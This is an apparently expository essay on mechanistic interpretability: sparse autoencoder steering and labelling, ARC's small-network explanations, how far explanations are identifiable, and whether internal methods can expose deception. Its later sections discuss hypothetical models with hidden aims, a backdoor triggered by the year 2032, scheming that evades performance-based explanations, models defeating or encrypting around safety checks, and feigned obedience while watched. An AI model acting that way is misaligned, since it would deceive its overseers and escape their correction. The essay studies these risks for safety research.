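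This result makes sparse autoencoders look better for steering, but the comparison overstates the improvement. The researchers kept only the 50 best matches between features and tags and chose the steering strength separately for each one, whereas Wu and others had used one setting for all features. The LoRA figures come from the original benchmark and its concepts. Prompting scored higher with the new, simpler labels, so LoRA might have too. Developers also usually start with a particular concept, and the dictionary may have no good feature for it. The study shows that the dictionaries contain some features that steer well, but it doesn't show that using them is a good way to steer.

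Another 2026 benchmark, CLaS-Bench, tests whether a method can make a model answer in a chosen language while still addressing the question. Averaging the activations for each language and steering with the difference scored 84.5. Doing the same with sparse autoencoder features scored 42.3. The two methods acted on different layers, so Lamsiyah and colleagues don't attribute the whole gap to the features.

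Features work better when the task is to remove something precisely. Barez and colleagues describe PISCES, a method that finds the features for an unwanted concept, such as biological toxins, finds the weights that write those features into the model's activations, and rewrites those weights with the features reversed. Accuracy on the unwanted topics fell nearly to chance, and PISCES damaged other knowledge less than competing methods did. Suppressing features while a model runs has had mixed results in removing several topics.

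A feature's value also depends on the task. Information about a text's language helps a developer who wants answers in French, but it interferes with a search engine meant to match questions and documents across languages. Researchers have used a sparse autoencoder to remove that information for this kind of search.

### People: can they read the features, and do they learn anything new?

People can't use a dictionary of 131,000 features unless the features are labeled, and there are too many to label by hand. Barez and colleagues describe the usual procedure. One language model reads texts that strongly activate a feature and writes a description, such as "Python code that reads and writes files". A second model uses the description to predict how active the feature will be on new texts. A higher correlation between the predicted and actual activity indicates a better description.

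A description can score well without being specific. "Python code" might predict a file-handling feature's activity quite well but also fit hundreds of other features. Lamsiyah and colleagues therefore recommend testing descriptions on hard cases, such as Python code that has nothing to do with files. Features found in untrained networks can also get similar scores, so a good score alone doesn't show that a feature reflects something the model has learned.

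Jørgensen and Hansen's results suggest that features are more readable than the older labels made them look, and that some of their apparent failures came from the labels or the judge. When they scored answers only on whether the concept appeared, their labels closed most of the gap between steering and prompting. They also found cases where the judge gave a zero for the concept even though the feature had clearly produced a topic close or identical to its label.

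However, labels that come from users' tags can only describe topics that people already have names for. This makes the method well suited to checking known concepts but useless for finding new ones, because it leaves out any feature that no tag fits, even if the feature represents something biologists or chess players would want to know about. Schut and colleagues did look for unfamiliar concepts in AlphaZero, but they didn't use a sparse autoencoder.

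Lamsiyah and colleagues see discovery as one of the stronger reasons to use sparse autoencoders, because researchers don't have to decide in advance what to look for. They judge studies by whether a method recovers the right structure, whether its features have clear meanings, whether it identifies computations the model uses, and whether it helps with a task. These four outcomes don't include whether a person has learned something. Until researchers run an experiment like the one with the grandmasters, the argument that people can learn from sparse autoencoders depends on what the autoencoders might find.

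Researchers in cognitive alignment can use the same dictionaries to test whether a model's categories match ours. A feature for the past tense should respond to both "walked" and "sang", and changing the vocabulary without changing the tense should not affect it. If it responds only to words ending in "-ed", the model may have learned a spelling pattern rather than the grammatical one a linguist would identify. These researchers would treat the mismatch as a finding about the model, while a developer who wanted to control tense would see it as a defect.

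### Why the verdicts differ

Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering with features as "controlled damage" to the model, which makes steering less useful in a product. But they find the damage reassuring for research, because it shows that a label describes what a feature does and isn't an accident of the texts used to choose the label. They also think comparing steering with prompting can seem unfair, since developers train these models to follow prompts.

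A developer who wants baseball in a poem doesn't care whether comparing sparse autoencoders with prompting is fair. Prompting works better, takes almost no effort and doesn't require training a dictionary first. The DeepMind team came to roughly this view of its own year of work on sparse autoencoders. But prompting is no substitute for the features if someone wants to know how the model represents baseball, because a successful prompt doesn't show which activations carry the idea. The features give that person something to test, and researchers used a related set of features to work out how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59.

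Lamsiyah and colleagues divide their advice the same way. Someone who already knows what to detect should start with a well-tuned probe, and someone who wants to control a model's output should first try a direction taken straight from its activations. A sparse autoencoder makes more sense when researchers want to ask many questions of the same model or don't yet know what they are looking for. This advice is sensible, but it doesn't settle whether the understanding gained from a sparse autoencoder is worth the effort.

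Some weaknesses also matter whatever the goal. One 2026 study used features to improve Gemma's judgements of whether a text is positive or negative. The gain was 37 points with one wording of the prompt and 3 with another. A developer couldn't rely on a method this sensitive to wording, and a scientist couldn't yet claim to know how the model judges sentiment.

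## Can a whole model be understood, and does safety require it?

Sparse autoencoders leave part of every activation unexplained. How much that matters depends on whether researchers could ever explain everything a large model does, and whether they would have to in order to know that it was safe. People often treat these as one question. If a complete explanation is necessary but impossible, nobody will ever be able to show that a powerful model is safe.

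Leo Gao thinks full understanding might be possible and would make safety methods more dependable. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, argue that it is probably out of reach and that safety can do without it. Neel Nanda has come to a similar view on both points, though he still works on interpretability. Paul Christiano believes that a full explanation exists in principle and that people may need one if current safety methods fail. Researchers can test whether full understanding is possible by trying to explain real networks, starting with small ones. Whether safety requires it is more a matter of reasoning about where a danger could go undetected.

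### Terabytes of weights and a paragraph of explanation

The weights of an advanced model take up several terabytes. An explanation a person could keep in mind would be about a paragraph long, or less than a kilobyte, which is over a billion times smaller. Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that anyone could shrink a model's behaviour that far. If it were possible, they say, the model itself could probably be far smaller too. They quote Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who said in 2018 that if simple rules could tell whether a picture contains a pedestrian, someone would have solved the problem ages ago. A short account has to omit something, and they expect it to omit the unusual cases, where many of the risks are.

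A paragraph surely can't explain a whole model, but few researchers are asking for one. An engineer can understand an aircraft from thousands of drawings without remembering them all. A large network can also use a simple method, as the one that learned modular addition did, although that network had only one task and a language model has many.

A reader who replied to *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* considered that nobody might need to hold all of a model's detail in mind at once, since a person could look up whatever a particular question requires. But to be certain of the answer, the reader argued, that person would also have to show that no hidden structure elsewhere in the model makes it wrong, which would again involve all the detail. If the person settled for an answer that is probably right, the reader saw little reason to call the work ambitious rather than pragmatic.

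Nanda described a case of such hidden structure to the podcast host Robert Wiblin in July 2025. David Bau's group had edited a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model then also gave train directions to Rome, as if the edit had replaced the old fact. But an edit can also leave the old fact in place and add the new one strongly enough to override it, and later work found signs of this. If someone mentioned the Eiffel Tower and then asked where Barack Obama was born, an edited model could answer Rome. A person who asked only about the tower would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

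According to the programme's summary of the interview, the most ambitious vision Nanda once had for the field is "probably dead". The phrase is the programme's, but it fits what his team at DeepMind announced that December. The summary also says he sees no way to understand models deeply and reliably before competition pushes companies to deploy AI that matches or exceeds people. This is partly a judgement about time, so it could be right even if full understanding is possible.

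Hendrycks and Hiscott also cite the field's record. In 2023, for example, DeepMind researchers spent months studying Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights, and found a group of components that seemed to carry out one task. Those components did worse when the format of the task changed slightly, so other parts of the model must also have been involved. Hendrycks and Hiscott conclude that such work has produced almost nothing. That is too harsh, because a partial explanation of one task is still a result, even though it falls far short of explaining the whole model.

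### Biologists and AI assistants

In reply to this kind of pessimism, Potts argues that neural networks should be much easier to understand than living things, because they are closed, deterministic systems that people designed and built. Biologists are undaunted by their task, and he thinks AI researchers should be as ambitious.

Researchers have better access to a network than biologists have to an animal. But people designed only the training procedure, and biologists have achieved a great deal without a complete account of any animal. The comparison therefore gives more reason to expect progress than to expect a complete account of a network. Hendrycks and Hiscott instead use biology to argue against starting with the smallest parts, since nobody explains an organism by starting with subatomic particles. They recommend starting with patterns across many neurons, an approach called representation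 engineering, which they have used to make models more honest and harder to attack.

AI systems might do the work that people can't. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano points out that mathematicians and physicists have eventually explained nearly every surprising pattern they have found in a calculation. He thinks trained networks differ only in being far more complicated. Gradient descent, the automatic procedure that adjusts a network's weights, finds behaviours that no person could design. He hopes a similar search could find the explanations, provided that explaining a behaviour is not much harder than finding it. He thinks it very likely that the explanations exist, but less than 50% likely that finding them is practical. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' labour obsolete.

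ARC's researchers already rely heavily on AI assistance. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that AI agents had found ways to reduce failures such as deception in a model, and that the best of these worked better than experienced researchers' ideas. The agents were doing research on training, where a benchmark could immediately show whether an idea worked. Interpretability may be harder to automate because it has no agreed way to score an explanation.

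Handing the work to AI also changes what it means to understand a model. ARC describes its approach as "ambitious" and "mechanistic", but perhaps not as "interpretability". An explanation that only a computer can use avoids Hendrycks and Hiscott's main objection because it doesn't have to fit into anyone's memory, but people would have to trust a calculation they can't follow.

### Parts that stand in for one another

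Self-repair is one practical obstacle to a full explanation. When researchers disable one part of a network, other parts take over, as with the stand-in heads that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small.

Suppose the model scores Mary 4 points above John, and one head supplies 3 of those points. Removing that head should cut the lead to 1, but a second head that had been contributing nothing now adds 2 points, so the lead falls only to 3. A researcher who judged the first head by the effect of removing it would credit it with 1 point instead of 3. Wang and colleagues also found heads that work against the correct answer, and these can cause the same error. If such a head responds to the first head's output, removing the first head also reduces how much the other lowers the correct answer's score.

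A full explanation is still possible despite self-repair, since Wang and colleagues found some of the backup heads and included them in their account, but it takes much more work. Their circuit has 26 heads, so testing each head alone takes 26 experiments, testing every pair takes 325, and testing every combination takes about 67 million. Hendrycks and Hiscott note that models often keep most of their behaviour even when entire layers are removed. They take this as a sign that the organisation of the parts matters more than any single part.

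### A quarter of the prompts

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that circuit tracing gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of their prompts, which is one of the few figures for how often a method works on a large model. It doesn't mean that they understood a quarter of the model, because the prompts were not a random sample of what people ask it, and insight into an answer can be satisfying but incomplete. Gao counts circuit tracing as ambitious work, but says it gives up some rigour to handle the most advanced models.

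The estimate dates from March 2025, and better tools may have raised it since. Even so, a method that can't satisfactorily explain what a model does on most prompts can provide good examples of how the model works, but it can't support a claim about everything the model does.

### Finding the second-largest number

Researchers who want more rigour have to work on much smaller networks. The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo*, released in January 2026, is a collection of trained networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, or weights. ARC believed it more or less fully understood some of them, the largest of which had 32 parameters. It had failed to reach that level of understanding for the next largest network it had studied closely, which had 432.

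These networks read a list of numbers and give the position of the second largest. The simplest reads two numbers, so it only has to find the smaller one. It has 10 parameters and two neurons. ARC worked out how to build a perfect version by hand. In that version, one neuron holds the second number minus the first, the other holds the first minus the second, and any negative result becomes zero. If the numbers are 3 and then 5, the neurons hold 2 and 0, and the network picks the first number.

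The trained network is similar but less exact. Two quantities that should be equal differ by about 1 part in 2,000, so the network sometimes picks the wrong number when the numbers are very close. ARC calculated from the weights alone that this should happen about once in 13,000 tries, and the measured rate was very close.

For ARC, an explanation is a calculation of this kind, which derives a network's performance from its structure without running it on examples. The easier of ARC's two tests is whether the calculation is at least as accurate as running the network on random inputs with the same amount of computing. The harder test, which ARC uses to define full understanding, measures in bits how much the explanation relies on coincidence. A check with two equally likely results counts as 1 bit. The explanation above needed 14 such checks on the weights and 4 on how the network combines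 its inputs. It also relied on two near-equalities of about 1 part in 2¹¹, each of which adds 11 bits, for a total of 40. ARC thinks it plausible that training had to make about 40 bits' worth of choices to arrive at this network, in which case the explanation fully accounts for the network's success.

This explanation goes through every case, and the number of cases grows exponentially with the number of steps the network takes. The 432-parameter network has 16 neurons, reads ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. ARC worked out approximately what five of the neurons do. Several of them track the largest number so far with one number left out. Using this idea, ARC built a 22-neuron network by hand that is right 99% of the time. ARC had learned a good way to do the task, but this didn't explain how the trained network does it. Most of the trained neurons couldn't be matched to the designed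 ones, and most of the remaining 11 neurons were too densely connected to separate.

ARC invited others to try, and readers posted their attempts in a thread that begins *Okay, you successfully nerd-sniped me into interpreting the model*. One reader described four of the neurons in terms of the largest number so far, the second largest, and how long ago the largest had appeared. Another found that disabling almost any neuron greatly reduced accuracy, and that the network seemed to encode its answer in two ways, depending on whether the second-largest number came before or after the largest. Asked to turn this account into an estimate of the network's accuracy, the second reader posted more analysis but wasn't sure it met the request. As of August 2026, the thread contained only partial accounts.

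The failure is sobering because language models can easily do this task and have many millions of times as many parameters. But a smaller network isn't always easier to explain. The modular addition network had 512 neurons in its main layer and used a neat formula, while this one has only 16, and each may serve several functions. The circuits in weight-sparse models are also easy to read because researchers trained the models to make them so. However, neither the modular addition explanation nor the weight-sparse circuits had to pass ARC's harder test.

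ARC has since done better with untrained networks. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) describes a method for estimating a simple network's average output from its weights, without running the network. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the method sometimes matched the accuracy of random trials with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. However, it depends on the weights being random, and training makes them non-random. The underlying paper, *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), lists trained, very deep and narrow networks as open problems. AIcrowd, which ran a contest with ARC in 2026 to improve the method, describes extending it to trained networks as "remarkably hard".

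### Finding a hidden aim and ruling one out

The best argument that safety requires understanding a whole model is that ruling out hidden aims seems to require it. A single well-placed probe might be enough to show that a model has a hidden aim, but to show that it has none, researchers have to rule out every place in the model where one could be.

If a model gives a million answers a day and researchers can explain 99% of them, 10,000 a day remain unexplained. These probably differ from the rest, because explanations tend to fit common behaviour first and miss the unusual cases that worry Hendrycks and Hiscott.

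Explaining every answer would not be enough either. In *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) imagines a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Researchers in 2026 could explain everything it did in their tests and still not know what it would do in 2032. More tests might not help. If one prompt in a million contained the trigger, a test of 100,000 random prompts would have about a 90% chance of missing it. Researchers would have to explain the model's mechanism, including the parts that are inactive during the tests.

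Even ARC's version of full understanding could leave out scheming. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* notes that scheming may contribute nothing to a model's performance, so an explanation that accounts only for performance need not include it. ARC's work on rare events partly addresses this problem. In experiments on untrained networks, its method sometimes estimated the chance of an event to within 30% even though the event was 100 times too rare for random trials to detect. If the method also worked on trained models, researchers could estimate how likely a dangerous action is without waiting to see one.

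So the argument from completeness is sound, but it shows only what certainty would require. Hendrycks and Hiscott's own approach doesn't offer certainty either. It can measure and adjust a representation of honesty, but it can miss a danger that the representation doesn't capture.

### Several imperfect checks

Nanda answers that no field of safety provides such certainty, and that people shouldn't expect it from interpretability. He had just said that finding deceptive AI with only medium reliability would still be incredibly helpful when Wiblin suggested that deception could be in the 10% or the 1% of a model that nobody understands. Nanda wants developers to combine several safeguards, so that one can catch what another misses.

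Suppose a developer has three checks, each of which misses a hidden aim 30% of the time. If the misses are independent, all three will miss it only 2.7% of the time (0.3³). But suppose there is also a 10% chance that the model can defeat every check of this kind. The chance that all three miss the aim then rises to about 12%, and adding more such checks can't bring it below 10%. The checks are still worth having, since any one alone would miss the aim much more often, but how far they can lower the risk depends on how often they fail together.

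Christiano expects methods for preventing malicious behaviour to stop working once people can't recognise that behaviour even when someone points it out, and he thinks many of them could fail at about the same time. He estimates a 20 to 30% chance that existing methods will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. He presents ARC's work as a backup for that case, so he doesn't claim that safety always requires it.

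Another reader who replied to Gao shared Amodei's worry that training on a partial check teaches a model to evade it. This reader expected full understanding to be more reliable because developers could correct the cause of a problem and not only the signal. A third reader added that, in the worst case, a model could encrypt its thoughts, making them unreadable with partial checks.

The record so far favours the pragmatists. Potts, who is optimistic about interpretability, concedes that most gains in safety seem to have come from testing behaviour, adjusting training and designing software well. He points out that when an update made ChatGPT flatter its users, people noticed the problem from its behaviour and, as far as the public knows, fixed it without finding the circuit responsible. If his own livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would have large teams of people and AI systems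 try to make it misbehave. He would also invest in interpretability for the long term, because he expects behavioural tests to fail as the stakes rise. Past gains are weak evidence about how well such tests will work then, since few of the models involved could hide much.

### Results that would change minds

ARC's open challenge is a clear test of whether full understanding is possible. A successful method would estimate the 432-parameter network's accuracy at least as well as random trials do with the same amount of computing. It would also have to work on copies with noise added to their weights, so that it couldn't succeed by luck. ARC would consider such a method a major breakthrough. Gao hopes for a fully interpretable version of GPT-1, an early OpenAI language model, which would be much harder to dismiss as a toy.

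Failure would also be informative. Christiano thinks that if ARC's approach doesn't work, there is a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months. Hendrycks and Hiscott's doubts now rest mainly on the limits of human memory. They would have a stronger basis if capable AI systems also failed to explain networks of a few hundred parameters, even with a great deal of computing power.

Researchers could best test whether safety requires full understanding by planting hidden aims in models and recording which models each check misses. If probes, behavioural tests and readings of the models' written reasoning all missed the same few models, the pragmatists would have less reason to trust a combination of partial checks. If each check usually caught what the others missed, even in models more capable than those its designers had studied, Gao and Christiano would find it harder to argue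 that safety depends on explaining the rest of the model.

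## Is there one correct explanation of a model?

Suppose two research groups each explained ARC's 432-parameter network, and both explanations passed every test but described different algorithms. One group might be wrong in a way the tests can't detect. The network might also run both algorithms side by side, or both explanations might be rough summaries of something messier. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the evidence they could collect fits only one value, and an explanation is similarly identifiable if no rival passes the same tests. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) points out that researchers tend to assume their explanations are identifiable. Wang and colleagues, for example, wrote about discovering "the circuit" that completes the sentence about Mary and John.

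### Something to find or something to build

Realists think that a trained network contains an explanation of its own behaviour, which researchers can extract. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call this the Explanatory View Hypothesis. They argue that networks must learn some of the structure in their training data, because they often answer questions that weren't in it. The steps a network takes from input to output then amount to a theory of the task, and they call an idealised account of those steps the "ur-explanation". They count a researcher's explanation as faithful to the extent that it predicts both the network's answer and its activations at each layer. Schoolbook addition predicts that Claude 3.5 Haiku will answer 95 to 36+59, but it doesn't predict the activations, which show no carrying.

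Ayonrinde and Jaburi base their main argument on one from the philosophy of science. Hilary Putnam argued that scientific theories predict new observations so well that their success would be a miracle if they weren't at least roughly true. By the same reasoning, Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue, a network that predicts well has probably captured something real about the world, and an explanation that correctly predicts what each of the network's layers will do probably describes roughly how the network works.

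They also conclude that the ur-explanation is unique, which doesn't follow, because two theories can make the same successful predictions but describe different underlying entities. Méloux and colleagues give the example of the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics.

Pragmatists see explanations as tools people build to predict or control a system, so the right explanation depends on what those people want to know. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes this view and lists *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams et al., 2025) among recent calls for a pragmatic approach. Part of the philosophical work is to settle what it means to explain a network before arguing about whether someone has explained one.

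Realists can accept some of this. Ayonrinde and Jaburi agree that the best explanation depends on the concepts its reader already has and on what the reader wants to do. Someone who needs a guarantee about a model's behaviour needs more precision than someone who wants to steer it roughly. A single mechanism can have many correct descriptions, just as a city can have a street map and a railway map. But if two descriptions of the same behaviour, at the same level of detail, contradict each other, a realist has to say which one is right and needs evidence to decide between them.

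Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose a Principle of Explanatory Optimism, which says that people can understand everything important about how an intelligent system behaves, given enough time and good tools. A weaker version says "most" instead of "everything". Ayonrinde and Jaburi limit both versions to systems up to some level of complexity, which they leave for others to define. They don't argue that the principle is true, but say that interpretability can't succeed if even the weaker version is false. Even if the principle is true, it doesn't imply that a model has only one correct explanation, because people could fully understand two rival explanations and still not know which to believe.

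### Two paths to one answer

A tiny example from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* shows how a perfectly good test can fail to single out an explanation. A model has one input, X, which is either 0 or 1. It copies X to two internal nodes and outputs 1 if either node is 1:

A := X

B := X

Y := A or B

The output Y always equals the input X. Removing A by setting it to 0 changes nothing, because B still carries the input, and removing B alone changes nothing either. Someone who removed one node at a time would conclude that neither matters, but removing both makes the model output 0 whatever the input is.

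Asking which nodes are enough to produce the behaviour leads to a different problem. A is enough without B, B is enough without A, and the two together are also enough, so three explanations pass. Choosing the simplest doesn't help. "A alone" and "B alone" are equally simple, and exchanging the two nodes leaves the model exactly as it was, so there is no reason to prefer either. Researchers can make progress only by forcing a node to a value it wouldn't normally have:

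| Test | Model's output | "A alone" predicts | "B alone" predicts | "A and B" predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| X = 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| X = 0, with A forced to 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| X = 0, with B forced to 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Only "A and B" matches the model every time. Philosophers call a case like this overdetermination, because each of several causes is enough to produce the effect.

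Ambiguity can also come from too little evidence. Suppose every French text in a probe's training data is a recipe and none of the English texts are. The probe might detect French or recipes, and testing it on a few French news reports would show which. More inputs can't settle the question about A and B, because the model has only two possible inputs and the researchers have already tried both.

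Too little evidence is mainly a problem for probes, saliency maps and sparse autoencoders, and the usual remedy is to allow fewer kinds of explanation. Too many sufficient causes is mainly a problem for ablation, circuit discovery and interchange interventions, and the remedy is to intervene in more ways. It was easy to see which interventions would help in this example, but in a large network a backup path may operate only in certain contexts, and nobody knows in advance where to look for it.

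### Counting the explanations of a small network

Méloux and colleagues studied how often trained networks are ambiguous, using networks small enough to check every circuit. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

They searched for explanations in two ways. In the first, they ran each possible circuit without the rest of the network and kept the 85 that still computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to read each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that fitted its activations. They found 45,543 readings, an average of about 536 per circuit. In the second search, they started from two formulas for XOR and looked for neurons that could represent each formula's intermediate steps. They tested these placements with interchange interventions, in which they swapped in activations from other inputs.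 Perfect scores went to 159 placements, including some for each formula.

Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number rose from 38 to 910,000 in the first kind of search and from 8 to 3,700 in the second. Fewer than 2% of the trained networks had exactly one perfect placement, and none had exactly one reading.

These totals exaggerate how much the explanations disagree. In another XOR network, Méloux and colleagues tried 56 formulas and found that four fitted perfectly, in 12 placements. Two of the four, "at least one input is 1 and they aren't both 1" and "it is false that the inputs are both 1 or both 0", are equivalent and use the same neurons, with the meanings of high and low activation reversed. Some of the gate readings are also hard to count as rivals. For example, two differ only in how a neuron would respond if earlier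 neurons indicated both that the inputs were both 1 and that neither was, which never happens in normal use.

Other differences are real, since the same formula can fit different neurons. But a network that performs more tasks may be less ambiguous. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell as they added gates, up to about four. This gives some reason to hope that language models, which perform a great many tasks, are less ambiguous than their size suggests. However, a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s had 3,209 perfect circuits in its small final section alone. Méloux and colleagues accept that the problem might disappear in much larger models, but think someone would have to show why.

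### Matching any algorithm to any network

Interchange interventions, the core of causal abstraction, are meant to be a demanding test of whether a network implements an algorithm. They depend on a translation between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables. Most researchers allow only linear translations, such as rotations, though the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under five assumptions, any algorithm for a task matches any network that performs the task if there is no limit on the translation.

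The network must solve the task, and the set of possible inputs must be countable, as the set of all texts is. Different inputs must produce different activations in every layer, so that the network never loses information about its input. For each possible output, every layer must have some activations that would produce it. The network must also have room to place the algorithm's steps in the right order. Sutter and colleagues argue that these assumptions are reasonable for real models. They prove that an untrained transformer would almost always satisfy the assumption about different activations if computers stored numbers with perfect precision.

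The network that adds three numbers shows why this makes the test too easy. Suppose it adds 1, 2 and 3 in a single step and never computes 1 + 2 separately. Because its activations are different for every input, an unlimited translation can assign the value S = 3 to the activations for (1, 2, 3). When researchers change S to 9, the translation back can supply whatever activations make the network output 12. The result matches an algorithm that adds the first two numbers first, even though only the translation performed that step. A rotation has to treat all inputs the same way, so it has much less scope for this.

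Proving that such a translation exists doesn't show that anyone could find it, so Sutter and colleagues trained flexible but reversible neural networks to do the translating. They used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is Juana. The proposed algorithm records in a single internal variable whether the giver is the first or second person named, then outputs the other name. The language models were from the Pythia family and had 31 million to 410 million weights.

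With a flexible translation, untrained models of every size matched the algorithm perfectly on test sentences. This result goes beyond the theorem, because an untrained model can't do the task at all. The two smallest models never learned the task, but a flexible translation could still match them to the algorithm after full training, though less exactly. With linear translations, the largest model came close to a perfect match only by the end of training, and its score rose roughly in step with its ability to do the task.

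In practice, flexible translations didn't match every algorithm to a network. In another experiment, small networks judged whether two pairs of items had the same relationship, meaning that both pairs matched or neither did. An algorithm that begins by copying the first item scored about 50% with every kind of translation. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their translating networks weren't powerful enough. For two other algorithms, linear translations worked much less well in the third layer than in earlier ones, but this difference vanished with flexible translations. Conclusions about where the network holds the information can therefore depend on the choice of translation.

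### A dead fish and random weights

Scientists outside AI have also found convincing patterns where none existed. In 2009, researchers scanned a dead salmon while showing it photographs of people in social situations and asking it to judge their emotions. They then tested many points in its brain without correcting for the number of tests. If researchers test 1,000 points and accept a 5% risk of a false alarm at each, they should expect about 50 false alarms.

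*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* uses "dead salmon" for any case where a method finds an explanation in a system known to contain no relevant mechanism. The untrained Pythia models are one example. In another, Heap and others (2025) used sparse autoencoders and found apparently readable features in transformers with random weights. This may be because random layers can still keep different words apart, so a feature can respond to one word even if the model has learned nothing about it.

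A simple check is to apply the same method to copies of the network with random weights and see how often they do as well as the real one:

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as high) / (1 + number of random copies)

If 3 of 100 random copies match the real network's score, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. By the usual convention, a value below 0.05 counts as evidence that the result isn't just an effect of the network's design. Twenty random copies are enough to get below 0.05 if none matches the real score. Researchers can also randomise only part of the network, or use partly trained copies, to answer narrower questions.

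*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports three trials of this test. In the first, probes predicted whether film reviews were positive or negative from the activations of BERT, an early language model. The probes did far better than guessing at every layer, but the test couldn't distinguish the trained model from the random copies at any layer. BERT may still have learned about sentiment, but these probes aren't good evidence of it. In the second trial, on parts of speech, only the middle layers passed.

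The third trial tested whether a Pythia model represents where places are. Before any layer had processed the vectors for the words in each place name, a probe could use them to explain about 45% of the variation in latitude and longitude. After the vectors passed through random layers, the figure fell to about 38%. The probe did better than this by the trained model's final layers, so training had added something, but much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

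Ayonrinde and Jaburi, the realists, also favour statistical tests of explanations, but they consider the usual thresholds much too lenient. The comparison with random copies is useful whichever side is right, but it can't single out one explanation. "A alone" and "B alone" could both describe the two-path model far better than a random one, and both would then pass the test.

### Ruling out rivals

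The most direct reply to Sutter and colleagues is to allow only simple translations. Their own experiments support this, because linear translations distinguished the trained Pythia model from the untrained ones. But they see no principled reason to prefer linear translations, since other studies have found concepts that models appear to store non-linearly. Linear methods also sometimes score above chance on random networks. Méloux and colleagues matched variables to neurons without even a rotation and still found many perfect placements.

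Another reply is that a translation that fits only by memorising examples should fail on new ones. This is a fair reason not to overinterpret the theorem, which guarantees nothing about new inputs. In the experiments, however, the flexible translations worked on test sentences held back from training. A harder test would use different kinds of sentence. Testing on new inputs is little help for XOR, because there are only four possible inputs and all the perfect circuits already get them right.

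Preferring simpler explanations rules out some candidates but often leaves several. Méloux and colleagues found that neither simplicity nor sparsity narrowed the candidates to one in their networks. They also ask whether it makes sense to reject an explanation because it uses one more neuron than an entirely different one.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends that researchers state their question first and then report every explanation that answers it equally well. Narrowing the question to fewer tests doesn't eliminate any of these explanations. If "A alone" and "B alone" both pass a set of tests, they also pass any smaller set, but adding a test can eliminate one of them. This is a mathematical result about explanations that fit perfectly, and the paper demonstrates it only on the two-path model.

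Extra interventions have already exposed some bad explanations of larger models. Some language models reason through internal vectors before they answer, instead of writing their reasoning out, and researchers had proposed explanations of how these vectors shape the answers. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, papers from 2026 by Aswal and others and by Cui and others cast doubt on these explanations, because the vectors often don't cause the answers. Ruling out explanations in this way is easier than showing that only one remains.

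### Who needs a single explanation

This problem matters most to people who want to know a network's true mechanism. If two incompatible accounts pass every test, they can't claim to have found the mechanism, even if one account is more elegant. They may still learn a good deal about the network from what the passing accounts have in common. In the XOR network with 12 perfect placements, all 12 assign the middle neuron of the first hidden layer to track whether both inputs are 1, and the neurons on either side to track whether at least one is. The placements differ mainly in which of those two neurons does which job, probably because either could do it.

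Causal claims about a single part of a model are safer than claims about the whole mechanism. Researchers can measure the effect of changing a particular attention head on particular inputs, and that effect has one correct value. But a large effect doesn't prove that the mechanism is located in that head.

Researchers who compare models with people should be wary of flexible translations between a network's internal states and a theory. If an untrained network can match an algorithm for finding the right name, it might also match a psychologist's theory of how people find it. Such a match is informative only if the researchers limited the translation beforehand and random networks fail the same test.

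Having the one correct explanation matters less to someone learning from a model. A grandmaster who plays better after studying AlphaZero's moves has gained something even if another concept would explain those moves equally well. An explanation can also help people predict and control a model even if it isn't the only one that fits. Makelov and others showed that editing activations can switch on a path the model doesn't normally use. Wu and others replied that explanations found with such edits still let people predict and manipulate the model.

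This reply has limits, because two explanations may work equally well for one kind of control but not for another. In the two-path model, anyone who wants an output of 1 can get it by forcing either node to 1, whichever explanation they believe. But if that output were dangerous, a developer who believed that A alone produced it might remove only A to prevent it, and the model would still produce it through B.

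## Do internal methods reveal deception that behaviour hides?

A developer who removed only A from the two-path model would notice the mistake as soon as the model used B. But if the model used B only when nobody was testing it, the developer might not find out until after release. Much of the safety case for interpretability rests on Amodei's claim that a model can disguise what it says more easily than what it computes. Barez and colleagues say that safety training and adversarial testing, which both work on behaviour, are not robust against a model that only appears to share its developers' aims.

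### Doubts from inside the field

Neel Nanda had suggested that researchers might find deception by examining random parts of a model and identifying their features and circuits. Segerie (2023), in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, argued that this was out of reach. Knowing how GPT-2 small chooses Mary over John when completing a sentence, he replied, doesn't help researchers detect deception. A feature that responds to guns doesn't show that a model is dangerous either, because a harmless model also has to recognise guns.

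Segerie's most serious objection came from another researcher, Evan Hubinger, who argued that a deceptive model doesn't have to be thinking about deception when researchers examine it. A robot that cleans a factory has no plan for what it would do in a jungle, and a model that has never had a chance to seize power may have no plan for that. It may only have learned that obedience is a good way to gain influence while someone is watching. Segerie expected that if DeepMind ever found deception in a language model, it would probably do so by ordinary prompting. Interpretability tools have improved a great deal since 2023, but Hubinger's point applies to any tool that reads what a model is computing at the time of the examination.

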